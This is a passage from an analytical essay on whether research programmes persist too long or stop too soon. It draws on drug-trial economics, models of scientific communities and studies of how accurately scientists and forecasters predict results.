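Early-stage companies took 61% of their drugs into Phase II, while established companies took 45%. In the early-stage companies' Phase II trials, tumours shrank in an average of 6% of patients, compared with 12% in the established companies' trials. The early-stage companies with the most cash advanced three quarters of their drugs, and only one of those 31 drugs reached Phase III.

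Guedj and Scharfstein infer an agency problem, in which managers serve their own interests at the shareholders' expense. A company that gives up its only drug must close or start again, and either could make its managers' specialised knowledge worthless. Senior managers at a large company can drop one drug and move another forward. Academic researchers may also have skills tied to a single approach, but the study covers only companies.

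A simple model shows how private interests lower the stopping threshold. Suppose a Phase II trial costs I and has probability p of success, and that success would be worth X. If the company stops now, it can sell what it has for A. Shareholders gain from continuing if pX − I is at least A. A manager who also gets a private benefit b from keeping the project alive will continue if pX − I + b is at least A. Solving for p gives their thresholds:

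shareholders' threshold = (A + I) / X

manager's threshold = (A + I − b) / X

In an invented example, success is worth $100 million, the trial costs $20 million, the drug would sell for $5 million today, and keeping the project going is worth $10 million to the manager. Continuing benefits the shareholders only if the chance of success is above 25%, but it benefits the manager above 15%. A perfectly calibrated manager who puts the chance at 18% will continue when she should stop. If her private benefit were above $25 million, she would continue even if she knew that the drug had no chance. No amount of evidence would then stop her while she had the money, whereas in the bandit model a long enough run of failures overcomes an overestimate.

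The model also explains why cash matters. Outside investors don't share the manager's private benefit, so if the company has no cash, they will fund the $20 million trial only if success is at least 20% likely. If the company has $15 million in the bank, it needs only $5 million from them, which they will provide if success is at least 5% likely. The manager can then apply her own threshold of 15%.

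Guedj and Scharfstein acknowledge that b, the manager's private benefit, could equally stand for over-optimism. In the example, a private benefit of $10 million has exactly the same effect as overestimating the chance of success by ten percentage points. The rate at which companies continue therefore can't distinguish private benefit from over-optimism, and the study has no data on what managers believed.

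The figures also suggest that the two groups differed in more than their reluctance to stop. If early-stage companies had started with drugs as good as those of established companies and simply stopped fewer of them, at least as large a share should have reached Phase III. But only 8 of their 96 drugs (8%) did so within the study's time limits, compared with 22 of 139 (16%) for established companies. Early-stage companies may have had weaker drugs from the start, or found it harder to pay for Phase III.

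Guedj and Scharfstein checked whether early-stage companies were pursuing drugs with lower odds of success but larger payoffs. The gap between early-stage and established companies in how often they began Phase II remained after accounting for each drug's market size and novelty. Drugs launched by early-stage companies averaged $12.7 million in first-year sales, compared with $99.7 million for those from established companies. However, that comparison includes only seven early-stage launches, and large companies presumably have better sales forces.

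Investors can add to the pressure to continue. Guedj and Scharfstein suggest that a venture capital fund may want a company to push a drug into later trials even when the expected payoff is low, because a company with a later-stage drug is easier to take public. The fund can then gain even if the drug doesn't work. They did not test this idea, because their study excluded privately owned companies. They also see an advantage in letting scientists keep control of their own companies, although this arrangement causes the problem. It gives the scientists a strong incentive to make discoveries, and some badly judged trials may be an unavoidable result.

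Funding conditions can also push companies towards stopping. *Real Effects of Equity Markets on Innovation* uses the chance movements of share prices in the months after companies announce clinical trials. A market downturn in those months cut the probability that a public company would take an early-stage drug to the next stage by 40%, relative to the average. A general fall in share prices is not evidence about whether the drug works, but it makes money harder to raise, which can be a sound reason to demand better odds. The result therefore shows that funding affects the decision, but not that the decision was wrong. Business reasons also seem to be ending more trials. Xtalks' *Clinical Trial Failures of 2026* (2026) reports an analysis in which terminations of companies' Phase II and III trials roughly doubled from 2013 to 2023, and commercial decisions accounted for more of the late-stage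 terminations.

### Delays that reveal nothing about the drug

In a paper accepted by the Review of Financial Studies, Guenzel and Liu offer the strongest evidence that past spending itself keeps research going. They studied 11,228 projects, each developing one drug for one disease, that US companies began between 1985 and 2019. Every project had finished a Phase I or Phase II trial and met that trial's goals, so the company could reasonably have gone on to the next phase. Companies still dropped 31% of the projects.

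Drug companies have to state in a public registry when they expect each trial to end, and the average trial ended nearly a year late. Once a trial is over, the extra time and money it took are sunk costs. A delay also uses up some of the drug's patent life, which if anything makes the project less attractive. But companies were more likely to continue projects that had run late. When the delay was one standard deviation longer, the share of projects dropped was 4.4 percentage points lower, which would take it from 31% to about 27%. For the median delay of three months, the difference was only 0.6 points.

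Some trials may have run late for reasons that also made the drug more promising. For example, a company that tried several doses would need more time but also learn more. Guenzel and Liu therefore looked for delays caused by something outside the project. A hospital has limited staff and equipment and can recruit only so many patients, so a trial is likely to slow down when other trials start in the same area.

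They estimated how many people took part in trials each year in each postal area, then calculated how much that number rose between the year a given trial began and the year it ended. They used the location with the largest increase, because a trial isn't finished until its last site is. A one-standard-deviation rise in this measure of congestion lengthened the delay by almost four months.

Guenzel and Liu then estimated how companies responded to the part of each delay that congestion predicted, a technique economists call instrumental variables. These delays reduced terminations by about as much as delays in general did. The result held when they measured congestion using only trials for unrelated diseases. Crowding by asthma patients at a hospital isn't evidence that a cancer drug works, so a company with sensible beliefs shouldn't become more confident in its drug because of the resulting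 delay.

Several other checks also support the sunk-cost explanation. A commercial database estimates each drug's chance of approval from a computer model and past results, and these estimates had no significant relationship with delay or congestion. Delayed trials had not tested more doses, and their drugs did not have higher expected sales. Companies also dropped fewer projects when trials became more expensive without taking longer. When exchange rates raised the cost of foreign trials by one standard deviation, the share of projects they dropped fell by 1.75 percentage points.

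However, the congestion measure runs to the year the trial actually ended, so in an area where trials are becoming more common, a late trial will tend to show a larger rise in congestion, whatever caused the delay. Some of the delay treated as accidental may therefore have come from the project itself. The lack of any link with the drugs' estimated quality makes this less worrying, but it doesn't rule out differences that the database missed.

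The paper calls this effect "excess commitment", but its sample included only projects that had met their goals, so few were plainly failing. Delay led companies to continue projects they would otherwise have dropped, and some of those projects may have deserved to continue. Among drugs for rare diseases, which often have few other treatments, a six-month delay caused by congestion raised the chance of reaching the market by 1.5 percentage points, from a base of just over 10%. Patients with those diseases may have benefited from the companies' reluctance to stop.

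The extra commitment does seem to displace new projects. A one-year delay led companies to start about one fewer new project over the following year, compared with a median of four. Most of the lost projects were for other diseases, so companies were giving up possible alternatives, although the study can't show whether these would have been better than the projects they kept.

### Whose reluctance it is

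Guedj and Scharfstein's explanation, that managers are reluctant to abandon their only drug, doesn't fit Guenzel and Liu's results. The average company in their sample had 136 drug projects, and the effect was nearly the same among companies with more than ten projects. Financial difficulties didn't explain the effect either.

The effect was about twice as large when the same chief executive was in charge at the beginning and end of the trial as when a new one had taken over, although the evidence for a difference is borderline (p = 0.057). Such a difference would fit Staw's experiment, since a new chief executive inherits the project and the old one was responsible for it. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) reports a similar pattern for company takeovers. In some mergers paid for in shares, stock market movements after the deal is signed change the final price. Buyers who paid more by chance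 were later less likely to sell the business. Going from the lower to the upper quartile of these cost changes reduced the rate of sales by 8% to 9%, and the chief executive who had made the purchase accounted for the effect.

Delay also had a larger effect when more of the chief executive's wealth depended on the share price. Guenzel and Liu suggest that these executives fear investors will see cancelling a delayed project as a bad sign about the company or its leader. An executive with that fear could continue a project despite knowing its exact chance of success. But if careers were the main concern, younger executives should have been more reluctant to cancel projects than those close to retirement, and the study found no significant difference. Guenzel and Liu conclude that a psychological motive, such as the wish to avoid admitting a loss, probably also plays a part.

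Even if sunk costs explain the whole effect of delay, they changed only a small share of decisions. If 100 typical projects each had one standard deviation more delay, companies would continue about four more of them. The effect is good evidence that sunk costs can prolong research, but it doesn't show that they do so more than overestimated chances of success do.

### When spending raises the estimate

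Someone who blames overestimated odds can reply that sunk costs work partly by making people more optimistic. Clark, in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, quotes the summary of studies by the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, in which people who had already put money into a project thought it more likely to succeed than people who had spent nothing on it. If executives react the same way, a delay caused by crowded hospitals could raise their opinion of a drug even though it gives them no information about the drug. Guenzel and Liu's design makes it unlikely that executives had learned something good about the drug during the delay, but it can't rule out that they had raised their estimate anyway.

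Overestimating a drug's chances may also create a private interest in continuing. Founding a company around a single drug takes an unusually high opinion of that drug, and once the company exists, the founder's job and reputation depend on continuing. That interest can then replace the overestimate as the reason to persist, so correcting the estimate may no longer change the decision.

The remedy depends on which of these is happening. If spending has inflated an executive's estimate, a forecast from someone who has spent nothing could help. If she knows the odds are poor but continues in order to protect her position, someone else may have to make the decision, or she may need a way to stop without being punished. To find out which problem it has, a company could record executives' private estimates before and after an accidental delay. A rise would suggest that their beliefs were inflated.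 If the estimates stayed the same but executives ended fewer projects, that would mean they had lowered the chance of success they require to continue.

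## The view that persisting at long odds is often right

Overestimates, sunk costs and career concerns are problems only if the work they prolong should have stopped. People have given four separate arguments that much of it should have continued. A success may be valuable enough to justify poor odds, society may gain more from it than the people who decide whether to stop do, a field may need a few members on unlikely approaches, and people may often give up too soon.

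### Payoffs that justify poor odds

The stopping threshold falls as the value of a success rises. In the bandit example, a good approach yields five times as much as the safe alternative, and a team that starts with a 10% estimate that its approach is good should stop after four years without a breakthrough, when its estimate has fallen to 4.8%. If a good approach yielded fifty times as much, the threshold would be 0.4% and the same team should continue for more than 16 years. An outsider who saw a decade of failure would then have no grounds for calling the team's persistence a mistake.

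The argument weakens when the alternatives also offer a small chance of a large payoff. If a good approach yields 50 a year but the best alternative yields 10 instead of 1, the threshold goes back up to 4.8%. Someone who defends one route to fusion power by citing the value of fusion power still has to explain why the money shouldn't go to another route.

When the odds are poor, a small error in estimating them can also turn an expected gain into a loss. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, cite estimates that over 90% of drugs entering clinical trials never reach the market, that an approved drug is worth $1.63 billion on average, and that direct spending is more than $1.4 billion per approval. If one drug in ten succeeded, the spending would be about $140 million per drug tried, and a company would need a success rate of 8.6% to break even.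 A company that mistook a 7% chance for a 10% chance would lose about $26 million per drug on average. Drug companies have thousands of past trials to learn from, but for a breakthrough with a threshold of 0.4%, hardly anyone could say whether the true chance was above or below it.

### Benefits that go to other people

A company deciding whether to stop will mostly count the benefits it expects to receive itself. Suppose a good approach would pay the company 5 a year but be worth 10 a year to society as a whole, while the alternative is worth 1 a year to each. If the approach starts with a 10% chance of being good, the company does best by stopping after four years, but society would do best if the company continued for eight.

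Frankel and colleagues tried to measure some of these wider benefits. For 17,630 drug candidates, they identified later drugs with similar molecules and added up the revenue from those drugs. Most of that revenue came from successors to candidates that had failed. In the late 1970s, for example, the Japanese company Sankyo found that the compound compactin lowered cholesterol in animals, but dropped it because of adverse effects. Merck developed a similar compound, which in 1987 became the first approved statin, and other companies then developed their own.

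Drug candidates unlike any earlier drug led to more revenue from successor drugs than other candidates did, although they were less likely to reach the market themselves. Companies were less willing to start human trials of these novel candidates, yet the novel drugs that won approval earned more than other approved drugs. Frankel and colleagues infer that companies hold novel drugs to a higher standard and invest too little in them. The pattern was stronger in areas where competitors were active, as we would expect if companies care less about lessons their rivals can use.

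Only 1,379 of the candidates won approval, so failed drugs could account for most of the successor revenue even if each contributed little. Similarity between two molecules also doesn't prove that the later developer learned from the earlier one, and novel drugs may earn more for other reasons, as the paper acknowledges.

A bigger limitation for the question of persistence is that the study looks at which drugs companies start testing. Merck could learn from compactin even though Sankyo had stopped working on it. Other people will usually learn less from the tenth year of failure than from the first, so wider benefits are a better argument for starting long shots and publishing the results than for continuing them. The argument is also weaker for public funders, who can count the benefits to everyone when they set their threshold.

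### Why a field needs a few holdouts

Researchers who agree on which approach is most likely to work shouldn't necessarily all pursue it. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images, or guess and build models, which is less likely to work. Every chemist rationally picks the X-rays, and at the end of the story they still haven't found the structure.

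In one version of his model, n chemists using a method succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the method's chance of working with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that only one of the methods can work. With N chemists in total, the number who should use the likelier method is:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

In an invented example with 100 chemists, one method has a 50% chance of working and the other has a 10% chance. If k is 0.2, ten people are enough to realise 86% of a method's potential.

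| How the chemists choose | Likelier method | Unlikely method | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the likelier method | 100 | 0 | 50.0% |
| Everyone tries to win a prize | 84 | 16 | 59.6% |
| The best split for the community | 54 | 46 | 60.0% |

The prize-seekers do almost as well as possible for the community, although none of them is trying to help it. If a method works, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so chemists leave the crowded method until they have the same chance of winning with either one. The 16 who choose the unlikely method know that it has only a 10% chance of working.

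This doesn't always work. If a method needs a critical mass of people before it has much chance of success, nobody gains by switching alone, and a large community can get stuck with everyone on the same method. Kitcher suggests that powerful laboratory directors could help, because they can move a whole group at once. He also admits that assuming scientists know the odds is an idealisation.

When nearly everyone abandons an approach, a discovery can be delayed, as happened with stomach ulcers. Researchers had suspected since 1875 that bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954, a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, but it used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. For about twenty years afterward, hardly anyone looked again. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that they cause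 most ulcers. The researchers who gave up in the 1950s had responded reasonably to what looked like strong evidence.

Computer simulations of scientific communities reproduce this pattern. Each simulated researcher works on whichever of two methods looks better, judging by their own results and those that colleagues share. If everyone sees every result, early bad luck can turn the whole community against the better method. Nobody then tests it, so the mistake isn't corrected. Communities whose members see fewer results, or start with stronger opinions, make this mistake less often. But if members both see few results and start with strong opinions, they may still disagree after 10,000 rounds. Communities therefore benefit from transient diversity, in which people pursue different approaches for long enough to test them properly and then converge. The best amount of sharing varies between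 simulations, but transient diversity helps in many of them.

Other models support keeping some variety. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) finds that when researchers are keen to copy theories that seem successful, their community discards bad theories well, but its best theories get worse. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) finds that mavericks stimulate followers to produce more, so a mixture of the two is ideal in many areas of research. An unlikely theory can be useful even if it is wrong. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) cites the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's argument that the failures of an accepted theory often become visible only when it is compared with an incompatible rival.

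A small number of optimists may be enough. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, analyse people who arrive one at a time, see all earlier results, and choose between two options with unknown success rates. If everyone picks what looks best, there is a real chance that nearly all of them end up with the worse option. The model's optimists judge each option by the top of the range that the results so far make plausible, which makes them favour options that few people have tried. With T people, the total loss from choosing the worse option grows no faster than:

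T × e^(−cη) + η/q

where q is the share of optimists, η measures how generous they are, and c is a constant. The first term reflects the risk that the group gets stuck, which falls quickly as the optimists become more generous and doesn't depend on how many of them there are. The second is the cost of waiting for optimists to come along. If only one person in twenty is an optimist, that cost is twenty times higher than if everyone is, but it doesn't grow with the size of the group.

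Unlike a team whose overestimate survives years of failure, these optimists become less optimistic about an option as people test it, because the plausible range narrows as results come in. The result therefore supports giving a neglected approach the benefit of the doubt more than it supports continuing one that has already had a long trial. All of these models also justify only a limited number of holdouts. If most of a field is still working on a failing approach, the same reasoning implies that some researchers should leave it.

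### Giving up too soon

People can also stop because they underestimate what more work would achieve. Lucas and Nordgren's *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance* reports seven studies in which people worked on a task, predicted how much they would produce with more time, and then continued. In one, 24 students spent ten minutes thinking of things to eat or drink at Thanksgiving. They expected to come up with about 10 more ideas in another ten minutes but came up with 15, and independent raters found the later ideas slightly more original. Comedians writing endings for a comic scene also underestimated themselves, though by less. They predicted 5.3 endings and wrote 6.1.

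In another of the studies, participants had a financial incentive to decide correctly whether to continue. They earned two cents for each idea about raising money for a charity, and after four minutes they could pay a small fee to work for another four. Of the 91 participants, 42 declined. They earned 17 cents on average, compared with 30 cents for a separate group who all had to continue. The harder the work had felt, the less likely people were to pay, even after accounting for how many ideas they had already produced.

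Some of those who declined may have had fewer ideas left, so they wouldn't necessarily have earned 30 cents. The tasks also lasted no more than 20 minutes, and every extra idea counted as a gain, whereas years of extra work in a research programme may produce nothing. The studies show that people can mistake difficulty for a lack of progress, but not that scientists underestimate their chances of a breakthrough.

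*How Does VC Specialization Backfire in Startup Experimentation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence closer to real research. It follows drug projects at start-ups backed by venture capital. The 160 biotech companies in the sample that went public had started about 12 projects each and had usually taken just one as far as Phase II. Projects progressed more slowly when a company's investors held smaller, more concentrated portfolios. When portfolios were one standard deviation larger, projects moved to the next phase at a rate about a third higher.

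Good start-ups might attract large, diversified investors, so Li and colleagues looked at venture funds that diversified because state pension funds investing in them had adopted environmental investment rules. Drug projects at start-ups those venture funds already backed then progressed faster. Companies with specialised investors were more likely to say they had dropped a project because of other priorities, but no more likely to blame a lack of money. Their slower progress appeared only in early-phase projects and in diseases with long trials. This fits the paper's explanation that investors may have to sell before a slow project shows good results.

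The study can't show how many of the abandoned drugs would have worked. It suggests that investors' deadlines, rather than pessimism about the science, cut projects short. Guedj and Scharfstein found the opposite problem in public companies with only one or two drugs, whose managers seemed too reluctant to abandon them. Whether drug companies persist too long or not long enough may depend on who controls them and how many other projects they have.

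Forecasters can be too pessimistic about a whole field. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. The public and superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved one.

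Some forecasters were too pessimistic about AI progress, but the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, was also too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* in February 2026 that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

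Many of these misses probably share a cause. Todd's early forecasts were too low partly because he wasn't sure that a speed-up in 2024 would last, which it did. A dozen forecasts that go wrong for the same reason are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve. The forecasts also cover a whole field with many competing teams and enormous budgets, and such a field can advance quickly while most individual approaches within it fail. Still, a funder who had relied on outside forecasters to judge whether AI research was worth continuing would have been too ready to stop.

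The bandit example shows how much such a mistake could reduce the chance of a breakthrough. Suppose the evidence supports a 40% chance that an approach is good, but the team puts it at 10%. With λ at 0.2 and a threshold of 4.8%, the team stops after four years without a breakthrough, when it should have continued without one until year 13. At year four, the evidence still supports a 23% chance that the approach is good. Stopping then gives the team a 22% chance of a breakthrough, 15 percentage points less than the 37% it would have had by continuing.

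In this example, stopping nine years too early does more harm than stopping nine years too late. For a team that reaches year four without a breakthrough, stopping early loses the equivalent of about 11 years of the safe alternative's output. The opposite mistake, treating a 10% chance as 40%, loses about three and a half years' worth. Overestimates would have to be about three times as common as underestimates among these teams to do as much damage. Stopping too early does more harm because it may mean missing a breakthrough that would have produced benefits for decades, while a team that stays too long loses at most nine years of other work.

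### What a vindicated holdout proves

In the 1920s and 1930s, most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move, because calculations seemed to show that this would require impossibly large forces. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit was one of the few who continued to develop the theory. Geologists accepted in the 1960s that continents move, and du Toit's work now looks like a good example of justified persistence.

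Kitcher sets him beside Joseph Priestley, who was still defending the phlogiston theory of combustion in the 1790s, when almost every other chemist had given it up. Priestley was wrong, and far fewer people cite him as a reason to keep going. Suppose 100 researchers each hold on to a theory with a 5% chance of being right, and five turn out to be right. If historians write about all five of them but only five of the other 95, half the holdouts in their books will have been right. A reader who judged persistence by those books would overestimate its success rate tenfold.

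Du Toit's success also doesn't show that his persistence was necessary. He died in 1948, and much of the evidence that convinced other geologists came from later surveys of the sea floor, which might have revived the theory of continental drift without him. Kitcher defends du Toit regardless of the outcome. He thinks it was good for geology that a small minority kept working on continental drift, and good for chemistry that Priestley and a few others gave phlogiston theory every chance to succeed.

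### Long odds without false estimates

Someone who blames overestimated chances for programmes persisting too long can accept most of these arguments. None of them requires anyone to believe that an approach is more likely to work than the evidence suggests. A big payoff or a wide benefit to society justifies continuing at lower odds, but it doesn't improve the odds. A field can assign a few people to an approach that everyone agrees is unlikely to work. A team that underestimates its chances should raise its estimate, but only as far as the evidence supports.

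Inflated estimates can even make it harder to choose which long shots to fund. If every applicant claims a 40% chance of success, a funder can't tell the approaches with a 10% chance from those with a 1% chance.

It is less clear whether anyone would do the work if they knew the real odds. In Kitcher's model they would, because the prize draws people to the unlikely method. With the numbers above, a chemist has about a 0.6% chance of winning with either method. But real careers also depend on smaller results, which an established method may provide more reliably. X's fusion team is a more encouraging example, since they took on an unlikely project knowing how weak the evidence for it was. However, they worked for a company that expected most such projects to fail, and many researchers don't have an employer like that.

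An overestimate may sometimes lead a company to persist for as long as society would want. In the example where society gains twice as much as the company, the company stops after four years if it correctly believes that the approach has a 10% chance. If it mistakenly believes the chance is 20%, it continues for eight years, which is as long as society would want. That match is luck, because a company that believed the chance was 40% would continue for 13 years, five years too long even for society.

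A funder could get the same eight years without any false belief by promising to double the company's payoff if the approach works. But money may not be enough to keep people working on something that will probably fail. Many of Lucas and Nordgren's participants turned down work because it felt hard, even though it would probably have paid. If researchers need hope to do the work, someone with a more accurate estimate of its chances could decide when it ends.

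## How accurately scientists forecast research results

If overestimated odds keep failing research going, the chances of success that scientists estimate in advance should be higher than their actual success rates. Researchers have compared forecasts with results for clinical trials, company projects, social science experiments and grants. Some forecasters had a stake in the work and others did not, and comparing the two groups helps show how much of the error comes from attachment to one's own project.

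### Investigators and their own trials

In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked the scientists in charge of 4,443 newly registered trials how likely each trial was to find a statistically significant benefit on its main measure, to recruit as many patients as planned, and to finish by the date in the public registry. The survey was unpaid and took at most five minutes. It received 740 replies (16.7%).

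By June 2019, the main result was available for 104 of these trials. More of them had a known outcome for recruitment or timing.

| Event | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive main result | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Finishing on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.55 |

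The last column, the area under the curve (AUC), measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen successful trial had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

The investigators overestimated their chances on all three counts, but by very different amounts. Kahneman's phrase "massive miscalibration" fits their forecasts of finishing dates, since only 14% of the trials they thought would probably finish on time did so. Their error about results was smaller, and 104 trials are too few to measure it precisely. The 43.3% success rate has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points either way, so the typical overestimate could be as small as 7 points or as large as 26. At the central figure of 16 points, the investigators overstated their odds of success roughly twofold, compared with sixfold for the overconfident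 teams in the bandit examples.

The investigators could also predict, to some extent, which trials would succeed. In a pair of one successful and one unsuccessful trial, the successful one had the higher forecast about three times in four. But each investigator forecast only one trial, so this doesn't show that any of them could have ranked their own projects.

Despite that knowledge, their forecasts of results scored 0.25, no better than saying 50% every time. Overestimation explains only part of this. Lowering every forecast by 16.3 points, the average overestimate, would have improved the score by 0.163 squared, to about 0.22. Many forecasts were also too extreme, and more than a third were at least 90% or at most 10%.

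The 22% of investigators who gave forecasts of 90% or more would find them hard to justify even for an excellent treatment. Researchers often plan a trial with enough patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect they hope for, so a treatment that works exactly as hoped will still fail one such trial in five. As Benjamin and colleagues point out, investigators who understand this should rarely put the chance of a positive result above 80%.

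For finishing dates, the same correction would have cut the error score by about two thirds, from 0.52 to 0.17. A forecaster who knew only that about 27% of comparable trials finish on time would have scored 0.14. Forecasts from base rates were also more accurate than the investigators' on recruitment (0.26 against 0.38) and about equally accurate on results.

These figures come from a self-selected minority of investigators, although those who replied had publication records similar to those of the rest. The trials with known results may also be unusual. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that successful trials report sooner. If so, the investigators' forecasts would have looked worse if every trial had reported.

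The investigators may not have believed the numbers they gave. Some may have wanted to sound confident about their own work. Others may have answered 50%, the most common forecast of a positive result, because they thought they were supposed to be undecided, since a trial is ethical only if there is genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. Almost everyone answered in multiples of five, which suggests that they didn't think for long. If investigators privately expected a lower chance of success than they reported, the survey overstates how wrong their beliefs were.

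Sixteen of the 104 investigators gave their trial a 10% chance or less of a positive result. They may have had good reason to run it anyway, because a well-run trial that finds no benefit can spare patients a useless treatment. That reason applies less to the 16 out of 281 who gave themselves a 10% chance or less of recruiting enough patients, since a trial with too few patients often can't answer its question. They must have begun for some reason other than a high estimate of success.

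### Companies and their projects

Companies have recorded estimates of their projects' chances of success since at least the 1960s. For *Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects* (1968), Meadows and Marquis collected records of 144 completed projects from five company laboratories. The estimates came from forms that staff filled in when each project was approved.

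Only two of the laboratories provided success probabilities that could be compared with outcomes. In one, at a chemical company, Meadows and Marquis grouped projects by their estimated chance of technical success and counted how many in each group had succeeded, then did the same for commercial success. Neither estimate usefully separated the better projects from the worse ones, although the commercial comparison rested on just 20 projects. In the other, at an equipment manufacturer, an earlier analysis had found that projects with higher estimates succeeded more often, but that the relationship was "too weak to permit very accurate predictions".

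These results may understate how much the staff knew, because the records covered only approved projects. If managers had already rejected the obviously weak proposals, the rest would have been hard for anyone to tell apart. Approved projects are also a poor guide to how accurately staff judged proposals in general, because selection favours proposals with inflated estimates.

Staff predicted costs badly too. Thomas (1971) wrote in *Some Evidence on the Accuracy of Forecasts for R & D Projects* that the limited evidence then available suggested cost estimates were "extremely inaccurate". Meadows and Marquis could test initial estimates of a project's total cost at two laboratories. At the one with the better estimates, they explained 25% of the variation in actual costs. At the other, a quarter of the projects cost more than 2.4 times the estimate.

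Unsuccessful projects also cost more than successful ones on average and overran their budgets by more. Managers may have kept paying for failing projects, or harder projects may be both more expensive and more likely to fail. Meadows and Marquis estimated that forecasting errors typically lead a company to spend more than half of its development budget on projects that don't produce a commercially successful product. Even a company that knew each project's exact chance of success could spend that much on failures. If every project it funded had a 40% chance and cost the same, it would spend an average of 60% of its money on failures.

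The estimate also depends partly on whom the company asks. Rubenstein and Schröder (1977), in *Managerial Differences in Assessing Probabilities of Technical Success for R&D Projects*, found that managers' relationship to the project and rank in the organisation both helped to explain why they gave different probabilities. The people closest to a project aren't necessarily the least accurate, since they may also know the most about it.

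Balthasar (1978), in *Calling the shots in R&D*, gave a more favourable account of forecasting at the Swiss drug company Sandoz, saying that subjective probabilities allowed a reliable estimate of potential success five to ten years ahead. This could be true even if the chemical company's experience was typical. Staff can be right about how many projects will succeed without knowing which ones, like the forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every morning. A company can use such a forecast to plan its factories and sales force, but not to decide which projects to stop.

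Drug companies now have good base rates. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) puts the chance that a drug entering Phase I trials will eventually be approved at 6.7%, using data from 2014 to 2023. To tell whether companies overestimate their chances, we would also need their predictions for those drugs, which they have little reason to publish. Some companies do keep records of their predictions, and *Probability Assessments to Support Portfolio Management at Eli Lilly* (Persinger and Andersen, 2025) describes Eli Lilly's evaluation of 26 years of its own estimates.

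### Forecasting other people's work

There is only weak evidence that people with no stake in a project judge it more soberly. Benjamin and colleagues describe an earlier study in which neurologists predicted the results of trials. It did not find that scientists involved in a trial were more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts, and both groups tended to be overconfident.

Outsiders can be good at ranking ideas by their chances of success. *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* followed 559 ideas that inventors submitted to an assistance programme. The programme's experts rated each idea on 37 attributes, then judged its overall prospects. Their forecasts accurately ranked the ideas by how likely they were to reach the market. Ranking ideas requires attention to their differences, but accurately estimating their chances of success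 also requires knowing how often such ideas succeed.

In one survey, cancer researchers greatly overestimated the chance that published experiments would replicate. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat influential laboratory studies. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 experts and 58 trainees to forecast the results of its first six replications in mice. On average, they gave a 75% chance that a replication would again find a statistically significant effect, and a 50% chance that the effect would be as large as the original. Five of the six replications had results at the time, and none succeeded by either standard. The experts' forecasts of significance had a Brier score of 0.55.

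Five failures are strong evidence against a 75% success rate, but not against a moderately lower one. If each replication had a 75% chance of working, and the results were independent, all five would fail about once in 1,000 times. At 40%, all five would fail about once in 13 times. The forecasters may also have trusted the original findings for good reason and underestimated how hard it is to repeat someone else's methods. Two of the five replications produced results that were difficult to interpret.

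When the project finished in 2021, it had repeated 50 experiments from 23 papers. The median effect was 85% smaller than the original, and fewer than half of the effects passed most of the tests the project applied to them. The forecasters had been too optimistic, but they looked worse judged on the first five results than they would have on the full set.

Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman also found that experts did slightly worse on the papers closest to their own field, though the difference was borderline. More confident experts did worse, and those with more widely cited work did better. But since every replication failed, the most pessimistic forecaster was bound to have the best score. Better scores therefore show only that forecasters were more doubtful, not that they were better at telling sound experiments from unsound ones.

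*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect forecasts of their studies' results before those results are known. The projects attracted 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 projects. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, while expertise in the study's field made no difference.

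More confident forecasters were again less accurate, this time across dozens of studies with varied results. Vivalt (2025), announcing the findings online, noted that most earlier research had found otherwise and attributed the result to a group of overconfident forecasters. A funder therefore shouldn't raise an estimate just because the forecaster sounds sure. Forecasters who were accurate on one study tended to be accurate on others, so their record is more informative than their confidence.

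The size of the overestimates is clearest in the five studies that Bowen reanalysed. Three tested nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, such as rewording a reminder. A fourth asked psychologists whether published studies would replicate.

| What the forecasters predicted | Average forecast | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits a week from 53 nudges | 2.5 | about 0.17 |
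| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people from 22 kinds of text message | 4.5 | 2.1 |
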